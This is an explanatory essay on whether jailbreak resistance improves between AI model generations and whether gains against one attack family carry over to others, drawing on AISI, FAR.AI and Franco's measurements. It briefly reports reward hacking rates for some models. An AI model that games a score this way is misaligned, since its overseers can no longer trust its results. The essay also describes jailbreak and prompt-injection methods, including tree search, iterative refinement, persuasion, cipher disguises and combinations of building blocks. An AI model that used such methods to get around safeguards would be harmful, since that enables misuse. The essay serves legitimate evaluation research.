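# Do safety gains between model generations carry over from one type of attack to another?

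## What does it mean to say that a new model is safer?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to reply to what a user types. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chat assistants on these models and release new models several times a year. With each release, the developer usually publishes a system card, which describes how it tested the model and what it found. In the card or the accompanying announcement, the developer often presents the new model as safer than the last. For example, in its 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol", an earlier model, citing offline tests and a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing.

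"Safer" can mean many things, but here it means more resistant to misuse, so that people who work at getting harmful help from the model succeed less often. Whether a new model is safer in this sense rarely has a single answer, because people attack models in very different ways, and a model can become harder to break in one way and easier in another.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and families of attack

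A model does not learn to refuse requests for malware just by learning from text, so developers teach it to do so afterwards. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, describe the usual methods: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example replies, and preference optimisation, which makes preferred replies more likely and others less likely. Here, refusal training means the part of this work that deals with harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse.

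Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field (the letters stand for "systematisation of knowledge"), break a jailbreak into steps. The attacker starts from a harmful request that the model would refuse and turns it into a different prompt. The model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply serves the original request. The judge does not look at the rewritten prompt, since the disguise may have changed its wording beyond recognition. Xu and colleagues sort the known attacks into seven families by the mechanism that does most of the work:

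- Signal-guided search changes a prompt piece by piece, and uses the model's output probabilities or internal gradients to see which change brings a harmful reply nearer.
- Shuffling attacks make small edits to the text, such as reordered words or stray separators, that a human reader sees through at once.
- Attacks run by a second language model leave it to that model to write and rewrite the prompts.
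- Multi-round attacks lead the model towards the harmful matter over several turns of conversation.
- Flaw-based attacks use a weak spot of the particular model, for instance its handling of ciphers or of less common languages.
- Strategy-based attacks rely on human devices such as persuasion, false framing and role-play.
- Template-based attacks start from complete stock prompts and try many variants of them.

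Other researchers group attacks differently. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with four families of attack. In TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), an attacking model grows a branching set of candidate prompts and drops the weak ones. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attacking model repeatedly reads the last refusal and rewrites its prompt. PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts) rewrites the request once, in persuasive terms. H4RM3L applies fixed disguises, including encodings, ciphers and a stock role-play. Xu and colleagues would split H4RM3L, putting the ciphers under flaws and the role-play under strategies. A family's success rate therefore depends partly on how researchers choose to group attacks.

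All of these attacks can also be divided into static and adaptive ones. A static attack uses a fixed prompt or template, whatever the model replies. In an adaptive attack, the attacker, human or machine, rewrites the prompt in response to the model's replies. TAP and PAIR are adaptive, and the H4RM3L disguises are static. One-shot persuasion does not fit neatly into either group, because the attacking model writes a new text for each request but never sees the target's reply.

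A good score against static attacks cannot stand in for a good score against adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Several of the defences guard against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. Two of these, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, rely only on how the prompt is laid out. A benchmark's static attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with defences that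 scored well on static tests failing in up to 50% of adaptive ones. Both papers compare defences, not successive models, so they are not evidence about progress between releases.

### Counting successes

A person, a model, a panel or a simple rule may judge whether an attack worked. The crudest judge is a rule that searches the reply for stock phrases of refusal and counts everything else as a success. This produces a non-refusal rate, the share of attempts that the model does not refuse, even though many of the replies it counts are harmless. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026), a study of Google's Gemma models, reports both this rate and the share of attacks that drew harmful replies. Of the attacks that an automated search had collected against Gemma 4, 33.9% were not refused, but only 12.3% drew a reply that the judge also labelled harmful. The first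 version of the paper reported the non-refusal rate as the attack success rate.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful under a stated criterion. Franco used a panel of five models from five companies and counted a jailbreak only when at least four rated the reply harmful. TAP produced 667 such replies in 7,826 attempts on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, an ASR of 8.52%.

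*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an ASR, such as that 8.52%, as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability is defined only once the tester has fixed what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might bring, and the conditions the attacker works under, including the number of tries. Suppose a prompt has a 1% chance of working on each try. One study the paper examines drew 392 replies for each request and counted the request as a success if at least one was harmful. Under that rule, the same prompt succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Both figures are correct, but the difference between them is not evidence of progress, because they measure success over different numbers of tries.

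### What counts as a new model

A generation is a new numbered model in a developer's line, and a point release is a smaller update within the line. GPT-5.2 is a typical point release. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, presents it as the latest model family in the GPT-5 series, with largely the same approach to safety as before. But developers choose the numbering, and a small change in the number does not guarantee that resistance to attacks will change only slightly or improve. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of its two GPT-6.2 models after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

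Developers sometimes update a model without changing its version number. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 under the same name and published new safety evaluations for it. OpenAI ran these at the lowest reasoning setting, where the model does the least working-out before it replies, because most use happens at that setting. Testing the same model at a higher setting could give different results.

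A model's resistance to attack can come from refusal training, which alters the model itself, or from filters that developers put around it to screen inputs and outputs. Readers can't always tell from a headline ASR which was responsible. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, chiefly in biology and cybersecurity. If testers found Fable harder to jailbreak than Mythos, the result would reflect those safeguards rather than a difference in training. From here on, "model" means the system as tested, including its settings and any filters.

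### A table of cells

Results of this kind fit in a table with a row for each model, a column for each attack family, and a count of attempts and successes in each cell. Franco's three models and four families make twelve cells, two of them empty because the newest model, Fable 5.1, was not tested against PAIR or H4RM3L. Testers can also divide the cells by type of harm. Mitra sorted attacks by strategy, encoding and harm category, which made 288 cells for each model.

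Write *p(m,f)* for the chance that an attack of family *f* draws a harmful reply from model *m*. The ASR in a cell is an estimate of this number. The gain against a family is the fall from the old model to the new one:

*G(f) = p(old,f) − p(new,f)*

A positive gain means the new model resists the family better than the old one did, and a negative gain means it does worse. A gain cannot exceed the family's success rate against the old model, so a family that succeeded 1% of the time allows a gain of at most one percentage point.

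Here is an invented example with two models and two broad families.

| | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 10% |
| New model | 2% | 14% |
| Gain, *G(f)* | +18 points | −4 points |

Which of two models looks safer can depend on the mix of attacks in the test. Suppose a tester draws 90% of the attacks from the static column. The old model fails on 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19% of the test, and the new one on 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 14% = 3.2%. A second tester uses the same two models and the same attacks but makes only 10% of them static. Now the old model fails on 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10% = 11% and the new one on 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 14% = 12.8%, so the new model looks less safe, even though neither tester made a mistake.

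In general, if *w(f)* is the share of family *f* in a test, a model's overall rate is the sum of *w(f) × p(m,f)* over all families, and the overall improvement is the sum of *w(f) × G(f)*. In the example, the two gains cancel when static attacks make up 2/11 of the test, about 18%. The new model looks safer than the old one if the static share is larger than that, and less safe if it is smaller. Because fixed templates are easier to run in bulk than adaptive search, the static share can easily end up well above 18% without anyone having chosen it.

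The figures are made up, but real studies do find gains against one family of attacks alongside losses against another, and the weights in real tests can also be uneven. Franco ran six fixed disguises on every harmful request, so these static attempts make up about 70% of all attempts against Opus 4.8. The model's ASR is about 2.0% when all four families are pooled, but about 6.2% when the static disguises are left out. Franco sensibly avoids the pooled figure and compares all three models on the two families that were used against each of them.

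One candidate for a neutral mix of attacks is the mix that users send, but attackers move to whatever works, so a mix recorded before a release may be out of date soon after it. Nasr and colleagues hold that a model should be judged against the strongest attacker. In the example, an attacker free to choose the better of the two columns succeeds 20% of the time against the old model and 14% against the new one, so the new model is safer by this measure. It is not safer against an attacker who only works adaptively. I see no way to choose among these answers without first saying which attackers the model has to withstand.

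### Three claims in one word

"Safer than the last model" can therefore assert at least three different things.

The weakest sense of "safer" is that the new model fails less often on average over a particular mix of attacks. A single pooled failure rate for each model is enough to support this claim, but it holds only for that mix.

A stronger claim is that the rate is lower in every cell. If *G(f)* is positive for every family, the average falls whatever the weights, but if even one gain is negative, the average rises under some mix. So a developer who wants to say "safer" without naming a mix needs this stronger claim, at least for the families in the table. The standard is hard to meet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 calls the model's performance on its standard safeguards evaluations broadly comparable to that of Claude Opus 5. In multi-turn conversations, however,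 the newer model improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. These cells are types of harm rather than families of attack, but an average can hide a decline in either.

The most ambitious claim is that the gains extend to attack families the developer did not train against. A table full of positive gains does not establish this, because the developer may already have known about and worked on every attack in it. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks (single methods that work across many harmful requests), and it reproduces, mitigates and retests the jailbreaks that people report. A successful retest is evidence that OpenAI fixed that jailbreak, but it does not show whether the fix works against families nobody had reported. Outsiders seldom know which families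 were used in training, so they usually cannot tell which attacks in the table were new to the developer.

OpenAI's sentence about GPT-6 Astra is compatible with all three claims. Most users, I suspect, hear the most ambitious one.

### Two things called transfer

Much of the research relevant to that last claim is about "transfer", a word with two meanings. One is the transfer of resistance from one kind of attack to another. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers to withstand one kind of distortion and then tested them on others. The resistance sometimes did not transfer, and training against strong elastic warping of the image even lowered accuracy under the other kinds of attack. For language models, the corresponding question is whether a gain against one attack family carries over, meaning that it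 comes with a gain against another.

In the jailbreak literature, "transfer" more often describes the attack. Angell and colleagues use it for a prompt crafted on one model that also breaks another. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example in which a single prompt draws unsafe replies from both a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a model with 125 million. Carry-over, by contrast, concerns two families of attack and the change from one model to the next.

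Attack transfer can be zero even when the new model is no safer against that type of attack. Suppose every role-play prompt that broke the old model fails on the new one, so none of the attacks transfer. An attacker who writes new role-play prompts for the new model may still succeed as often as before. In that case, there was no gain against role-play that could carry over to persuasion or automated search.

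## Are newer generations harder to jailbreak overall?

The best-defended systems have become much harder to jailbreak for the harms that worry their developers most, but there is little evidence of a broader improvement. Experts who broke one leading system's biology safeguards in minutes later spent most of a working day on another's. Other testers found that some newer models resisted attacks no better than the models they replaced, and a few did worse.

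### From minutes to hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, has the most striking measurement of progress. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose testers act as attackers, often in partnership with the companies that built the models. They measure how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests.

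In one test, an expert needed about 10 minutes to get a system to help with biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. On a leading system released six months after the first, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. AISI puts the increase in effort at roughly 40 times. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to build anything like the second attack.

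The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is a crude measure. Davies, who helps run this testing, calls it "pretty rough" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* and says his team is working on better ones. But unlike a success rate on fixed prompts, it comes from an adaptive test, so a developer can't do well just by blocking last year's prompts. When the time rises from minutes to hours, the well-known attacks have stopped working and the expert has found no easy substitute.

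Developers report progress too. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 showed "substantial improvements" in several areas, including resistance to misuse. Davies's team worked with OpenAI on that model and still found a number of attacks, which they then worked together to fix. AISI measures how long safeguards delay a skilled attacker, and so far it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

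The 40-fold figure comes from comparing two systems, which the Institute does not name or say came from the same developer. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, nevertheless describes the rise as one "between model generations", which most readers will take to mean an old and a new model in the same line. If the two systems came from different companies, the comparison mixes change over time with the difference between companies, which can be large. Davies mentions that some of the latest models took his team about 30 minutes to break and others, from other providers, about five hours, a tenfold gap between models of about the same age. If a gap of that size accounted for part of the 40-fold rise, only a fourfold improvement would remain.

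Luck also affects these times, since each comes from a single search. Suppose, as a simplification, that an expert has the same small chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work. Search times then vary widely around their average. If the second system is *r* times as hard as the first, the chance that its search takes at least 42 times as long is *r*/(*r* + 42). For two equally hard systems, that chance is 1 in 43, so luck alone is a poor explanation. If the second system is only five times as hard, the chance is 5 in 47, or about 11%, which is not negligible. The times are therefore decent evidence that the second system was harder, but weak evidence that it was 40 times harder. The attacks themselves are more persuasive than the times, because the expert could look up the one that broke the first system but not the one that broke the second.

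### Effort or intelligence?

The second system may have resisted jailbreaking because it was smarter. Davies recalls that when he entered the field, some people expected jailbreaks to fade away as models got better at understanding their situation. If that were right, each generation would be somewhat safer against every kind of harm, even without extra safety work.

AISI attributes the improvement to companies working harder on their defences. It credits new forms of safety training, such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. It also credits monitors that screen conversations as they happen, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and a greater effort to find universal jailbreaks and block them quickly.

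To check the rival explanation, the Institute used data from a competition it ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. People attacked many models in a range of situations, and the Institute compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions used here as a rough measure of general ability. The R² was 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31), so differences in GPQA scores accounted for a little under 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies acknowledges that more capable models were slightly more resistant, but the differences were small compared with a 40-fold change.

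That result alone is not conclusive, because the competition compared models from different developers, and capability might matter more or less within one developer's line. GPQA is also a narrow test. Better evidence comes from a single model that Davies's team attacked for different purposes. The team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to get help with other kinds of harm. Since the model was the same, its general ability cannot explain the gap. Davies attributes it to companies' dedicated work on a small set of dangerous requests.

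Greater ability can help the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of a conversation in a language or encoding that the main model understands but a weaker monitoring model does not. A new generation that understands more languages and encodings would then be easier to misuse, unless the developer also improved the monitor.

OpenAI's recent work on a different kind of attack shows a similar pattern. In distillation, rivals train their own model on another model's outputs, which can give it similar abilities but none of the safeguards. The most valuable material for this purpose is the model's protected reasoning, the working it does before it answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test of whether an automated, adaptive attacker could extract that reasoning. The average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and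 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

This is a huge gain on OpenAI's internal test, against a threat that OpenAI had singled out. But OpenAI also noticed regressions in jailbreak resistance in the GPT-6.2 models. It adjusted their refusal boundaries, which thezvi regards as a partial remedy. The sentence he quotes from OpenAI gives neither the size of the regressions nor the attacks that exposed them, so nobody outside the company can compare the loss with the gain. Still, it would be hard to argue that the work on protected reasoning made the models more resistant in general.

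### Where the progress is

AISI's times are more informative when compared with each other, because they differ nearly as much within a single period as between the two systems six months apart.

| What the testers compared | Easier case | Harder case | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems, six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 | UK AI Security Institute |
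| One model, other harms and biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours | about 30 | Davies |
| Recent models from different providers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 | Davies |

Newer models may not be harder to jailbreak for harms outside biology, such as fraud. A recent, well-defended model took about 10 minutes to jailbreak for a harm outside biology, about as long as biology took on the older system in the first row. The Institute gives no time for other harms on that older system, so we can't tell how much defenses outside biology improved, if at all.

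Developers have good reason to start with biology, because the worst outcome there is so bad. It may also be an easier place to start, since the Institute points out that a company can more freely block a category of request that has few harmless uses. The Institute also notes that a monitor built for one category may do nothing about the rest. Even in well-defended categories, its testers found that some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

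Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are harder to safeguard. Users can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any monitors, and developers cannot fix copies that have already been downloaded. AISI has seen much less progress in safeguarding these models, even in academic work. A new open-weight generation may refuse more requests than the last, but its safeguards may still do little to stop someone willing to modify the model.

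The Institute concludes that progress "can seem rapid or very muted", depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one looks at. This is a sensible reading of its data. The 40-fold figure describes two leading systems in one of the most heavily defended domains, so it is a poor summary of progress across AI models in general.

### What league tables can and cannot show

AISI keeps its systems anonymous, but several newer rankings name the models they test, so particular models can be compared. The most detailed is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California. It tested four flagship models in July 2026 against the same collection of attacks.

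They first broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, taken mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Some blocks carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document for the model to complete. Others add a persona or an appeal to authority, encode the text, or follow up on the model's first answer. The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 of these at random and assembled another 500 with expert guidance. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

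| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

About 6% of random combinations worked against Grok 4.5, and about 1.8% worked against Gemini 3.1 Pro. With expert guidance, the success rate rose to 77% for Grok and 46% for Gemini. The experts mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed. The two methods' success rates were almost perfectly correlated across the ten model-domain pairs (two models, five domains).

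The dollar figures for the two strongest models are lower bounds, since the testers found nothing. These bounds depend partly on how hard the testers looked, and a longer search that also found nothing would have raised them, even with the same models. Zero successes in 1,000 attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), makes a stronger claim about Grok 4.5 than the technical report does. It says $58 is enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from the model "across every domain". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and the expert-guided search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

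A ranking like this compares companies on one date, but it can show that a model's recency is a poor guide to its resistance. Timm and colleagues also tested two superseded models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks in either. Both resisted attacks that broke the current flagships of xAI and Google. For someone choosing a model in July 2026, the developer's name would have been far more informative than the release date. The differences between companies also matter for public safety, because an attacker who fails with one company's model can try another's.

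The ranking can't show whether Anthropic and OpenAI made progress, because their older models (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) and their newer ones (Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) all scored zero. The older models' failure rate was already too low for the test to detect, so the test couldn't have measured even a large improvement.

Despite these zeros, the older models could still have had weaknesses, and Franco's adaptive search did draw harmful replies from Opus 4.8. The results don't conflict, because Franco counted single harmful replies, while FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on most requests in a domain. All of FAR.AI's attacks are also static, including the ones that experts helped to build, so its results provide little evidence about an attacker who keeps adapting.

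The announcement fairly criticizes developers for usually comparing a new model with their own previous one, which shows the public whether the model has improved but not whether it is secure. Ranking among the most secure models on a common standard, however, doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better than its predecessor.

Two further rankings appeared on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations and covers 56 models. Only one of the five, which the company developed itself, focuses on whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. Models also get credit for answering harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come first, but refusing harmful requests counts for more.

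That is a reasonable way to score a product, but it makes the index hard to use as a measure of jailbreak resistance over time. In an invented example, the score is an average of two rates, with refusals of harmful requests counted double. The old model refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones, so it scores about 91.7. The new model refuses 94% of harmful requests but answers only 85% of harmless ones, so it scores 91.0. The new model refuses more harmful requests but ranks lower. Similarly, a model that refused fewer harmful requests but answered more harmless ones could climb the index while becoming easier to misuse.

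Artificial Analysis also tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models without any safety classifiers. These are the conditions a determined attacker would face, but a gap between the two groups may come from the classifiers rather than the models.

The other ranking is the Frontier Hazard Tracker. Gray Swan's press release (2026) says that the tracker has 17 benchmarks and that the company funds these public evaluations itself. Gray Swan also evaluates models privately for AI companies, and it has published a conflict-of-interest policy. Several of the benchmarks are unrelated to jailbreaks, including one that measures reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, gives some early results. OpenAI's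 GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. On prompt injection, however, two other Google models did best. Attackers who had up to 15 attempts compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. An overall safety ranking of developers would depend heavily on how these tests were weighted.

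The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. This tempers the good news from AISI, which saw the clearest progress in biology. It is also consistent with AISI's experts eventually getting past the safeguards.

Rankings like these could become good evidence about differences between generations if their owners ran the same tests on each new model. But a fixed security test soon becomes less useful because developers learn to pass it. FAR.AI plans to revise its methods as attacks and defences develop. That makes sense for security, but comparing a new model with one tested in July 2026 will then require running the older model through the revised test.

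### Newer versions that were no better

Researchers who have followed particular model families have found little support for the idea that each version is safer than the last. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of three families: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 1 to 3, and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 to 3. Its jailbreak tests used three automated methods. GPTfuzz makes random changes to human-written jailbreak templates, while PAIR and TAP are the adaptive searches described in the previous section.

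The researchers conclude that updates do not consistently make models more robust, but they tested more than jailbreaks. They also measured whether small changes in wording led a model to misclassify a sentence, and whether it could pick out a correct answer placed beside a false one. GPT-3.5 v1106, one of their main examples, did worse on both of those tests than the versions before and after it, but better on jailbreaks. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were somewhat more robust overall. So the OpenAI results are, if anything, mild evidence of progress on jailbreaks.

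The study's evidence against progress comes from the open-weight families. In many cases, upgrading to a newer Llama or Qwen model brought no improvement, and the Llama 3 models did much worse across all the tests. Larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones. This agrees with AISI's finding, based on different models and attacks, that general ability alone does little for safety.

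Liu and colleagues also ran weekly tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from early 2024, to catch small changes that OpenAI had made within a version. These tests measured only misclassification, so they aren't direct evidence about jailbreaks, but they show that a model's behavior can change from one month to the next while its name stays the same.

The study appeared in 2026, but the models it tested are old. GPT-4o came before the whole GPT-5 line, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. The results are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how well current models resist attack. They still refute the claim that a newer version is always safer, since one counterexample is enough to do that, however old it is.

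Timm and colleagues found a more recent counterexample when they compared Grok 4.5 with the earlier Grok 4.3. The experts' combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number of universal jailbreaks, and random search found more in total on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3. On these figures, Grok 4.5 could truthfully be described as safer in biology but less safe overall.

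Grok 4.5's number suggests a point release with small changes rather than a new generation, but Claude Opus 5.5 showed a similar pattern in long conversations, where it improved on biological weapons and got worse elsewhere. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and nobody outside xAI knows how much of the company's effort went into biology. Both cases would fit, though, if companies put most of their work into the most dangerous category and less into other kinds of harm.

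Most of these comparisons show that progress was absent or uneven in certain places, and none shows that models in general are getting easier to jailbreak. A study that reports "no consistent improvement" may include many models that did improve. Results for Llama and Qwen are also a poor guide to services such as ChatGPT or Claude, because the developers of Llama and Qwen cannot control how people run them, while a company that hosts its own model can put filters around it and update them at any time.

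### How both can be right

The two bodies of evidence mostly cover different domains. AISI's largest gain is in biology, while Grok's losses were in other areas. Even a single model can be 30 times harder to jailbreak for one type of harm than for another. A developer that devoted a whole year to biology could produce the 40-fold rise without changing anything else.

The attackers differ as well. An AISI expert works for hours, uses every available technique and stops after finding one attack that works on almost all requests. An automated method such as PAIR follows a set procedure for each request, and the researchers record how often it succeeds. FAR.AI's attackers combine known techniques without looking at the replies. These measures can move in opposite directions on the same pair of models.

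Suppose a published jailbreak works on 95% of harmful requests to an old model, while ordinary role-play prompts succeed 5% of the time. The developer blocks that jailbreak in the new model, but the new model is also more willing to answer borderline questions, and role-play now succeeds 12% of the time. An expert looking for a universal jailbreak needs most of a day instead of a few minutes, while a tester who sends both models the same role-play prompts sees the success rate more than double. The expert would conclude that the new model is safer and the tester that it is less safe, though both would have described their results correctly.

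Which measure matters more depends on the danger. Building a biological weapon takes many questions over a long period, so an attacker needs a method that keeps working, and the time it takes to find a universal jailbreak is close to the right measure. For harassment or a convincing fraudulent message, a single reply may be enough, so the success rate of ordinary attempts is the better guide.

The time experts need to jailbreak a model also changes after the test is over. Davies notes that attackers have answered each advance in defence with more sophisticated methods. The attack that took seven hours to develop would take the next person minutes to use if someone published it and the developer did not respond. The first of AISI's two systems was broken so quickly because someone else had already developed the attack. A new model may therefore look stronger than an old one partly because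 fewer people have had a chance to attack it. To separate this effect from better defences, testers would have to compare the models at the same age, or give their experts no access to earlier attacks on either.

Finally, the systems differ. AISI's gains came from companies that added layers of protection to models they host themselves. Much of the evidence against steady progress comes from open-weight models, where such layers are optional, and from companies that were far behind the leaders on FAR.AI's results. The leaderboard's announcement attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. FAR.AI did not measure anyone's spending, but the explanation matches AISI's. If it is correct, resistance to jailbreaks should rise in the products and domains where a company keeps investing in it, and buyers should be able to infer very little from a higher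 version number alone.

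## Does a gain against one attack family extend to the others?

A gain against one attack family often extends to others, but its size is a poor guide to the size of the other gains, and it sometimes comes with a loss against another family. The most detailed evidence on recent models comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Nicola Franco's study of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 against every family. Fable 5.1 did worse overall than both earlier models, although it improved further on one part of the test.

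### Three Claude models

The study uses 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories. An open-weight model wrote the prompts for the persuasion, refinement and tree-search attacks. Franco chose one that no longer refuses harmful work, so that refusals by the attacking model would not distort the results.

Franco scored the results in two stages. During an attack, a scoring model flagged replies that looked harmful. Afterwards, the panel of five models (from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek) reviewed the flagged replies, and a jailbreak counted only if four of the five agreed. The panel threw out a great deal. For example, it confirmed only 15.5% of the replies flagged when PAIR, the attack that keeps rewriting one prompt, was at work on Opus 4.8. But it never saw a reply that the scoring model had missed, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher than these:

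| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (PAIR) | 7.66% (partial) | 4.70% (partial) | not run |
| One-shot persuasion (PAP) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static disguises (H4RM3L) | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| TAP and PAP together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The last row is the fairest overall comparison because all three models faced both of its attack families on every request, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. PAIR covered 38 of the 55 subcategories on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5. Franco dropped PAIR on Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

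### From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5

This is the cleaner of the two comparisons because both models faced the same attacking model. Attacks succeeded less often against Fable 5 in all four families, so in that sense the gains carried over.

How evenly the gains carried over depends on whether they are measured in percentage points or as proportions. In percentage points, the gain was largest against tree search (3.5 points), followed by persuasion (2.6) and the static disguises (0.13). The static disguises hardly ever worked on Opus 4.8, so their success rate could not fall by many points. Proportionally, successful persuasion attacks fell by 86%, from 235 to 33, and successful disguises by 79%, from 80 to 17, but successful tree searches fell by only 41%, from 667 to 393.

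The gains in the family totals also did not hold for every type of harm. Across ten types of harm and the three attack families with complete results, Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in 27 of 30 combinations. The three exceptions were all under tree search. Successful attacks rose from 29 to 39 on information and politics, from 80 to 94 on what Franco calls decision and cognitive harms (such as bad medical or financial advice and psychological manipulation), and from 79 to 81 on ethical and social harms, which is no real change. In the same three categories, successful persuasion attacks fell from 8 to 2, from 40 to 10 and from 29 to 6. So on the same harmful requests, persuasion worked much less often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, but tree search worked at least as often.

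PAIR shows a similar pattern, although its headline figures are hard to compare because the two models faced different subcategories. Judging by the counts, both campaigns fully covered three categories. Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, PAIR's successes fell from 134 to 2 on cybersecurity and from 23 to 12 on privacy, but rose from 63 to 91 on ethical and social harms. Excluding cybersecurity, Fable 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 in these categories, with 103 successful attacks against it compared with 86.

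Cybersecurity is the best example of a gain that extended across attack families. The success rate fell from 11.4% to 0.6% for tree search, from 18.5% to 0.3% for PAIR, from 7.0% to zero for persuasion and from 0.5% to zero for the static disguises. One would expect this pattern from a safeguard that reacts mainly to the subject of a conversation and little to how the user got there. Anthropic's later Fable 5.2 has stricter safeguards on cybersecurity than its sibling model Mythos, so Fable 5 may already have had a similar safeguard. However, Franco tested the models from outside and could not see whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a filter.

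### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

The next release lost ground on both of the families that Franco ran. Tree search went back up to 8.75%, about where it had been on Opus 4.8. Persuasion rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, an 18-fold increase, and ended at two and a half times the Opus 4.8 rate. This matters in practice because persuasion takes only one message, and on Fable 5.1 it worked nearly as often as a full tree search. (Franco at one point calls persuasion the most effective attack on Fable 5.1, but the counts put tree search slightly ahead, at 685 successes to 597.)

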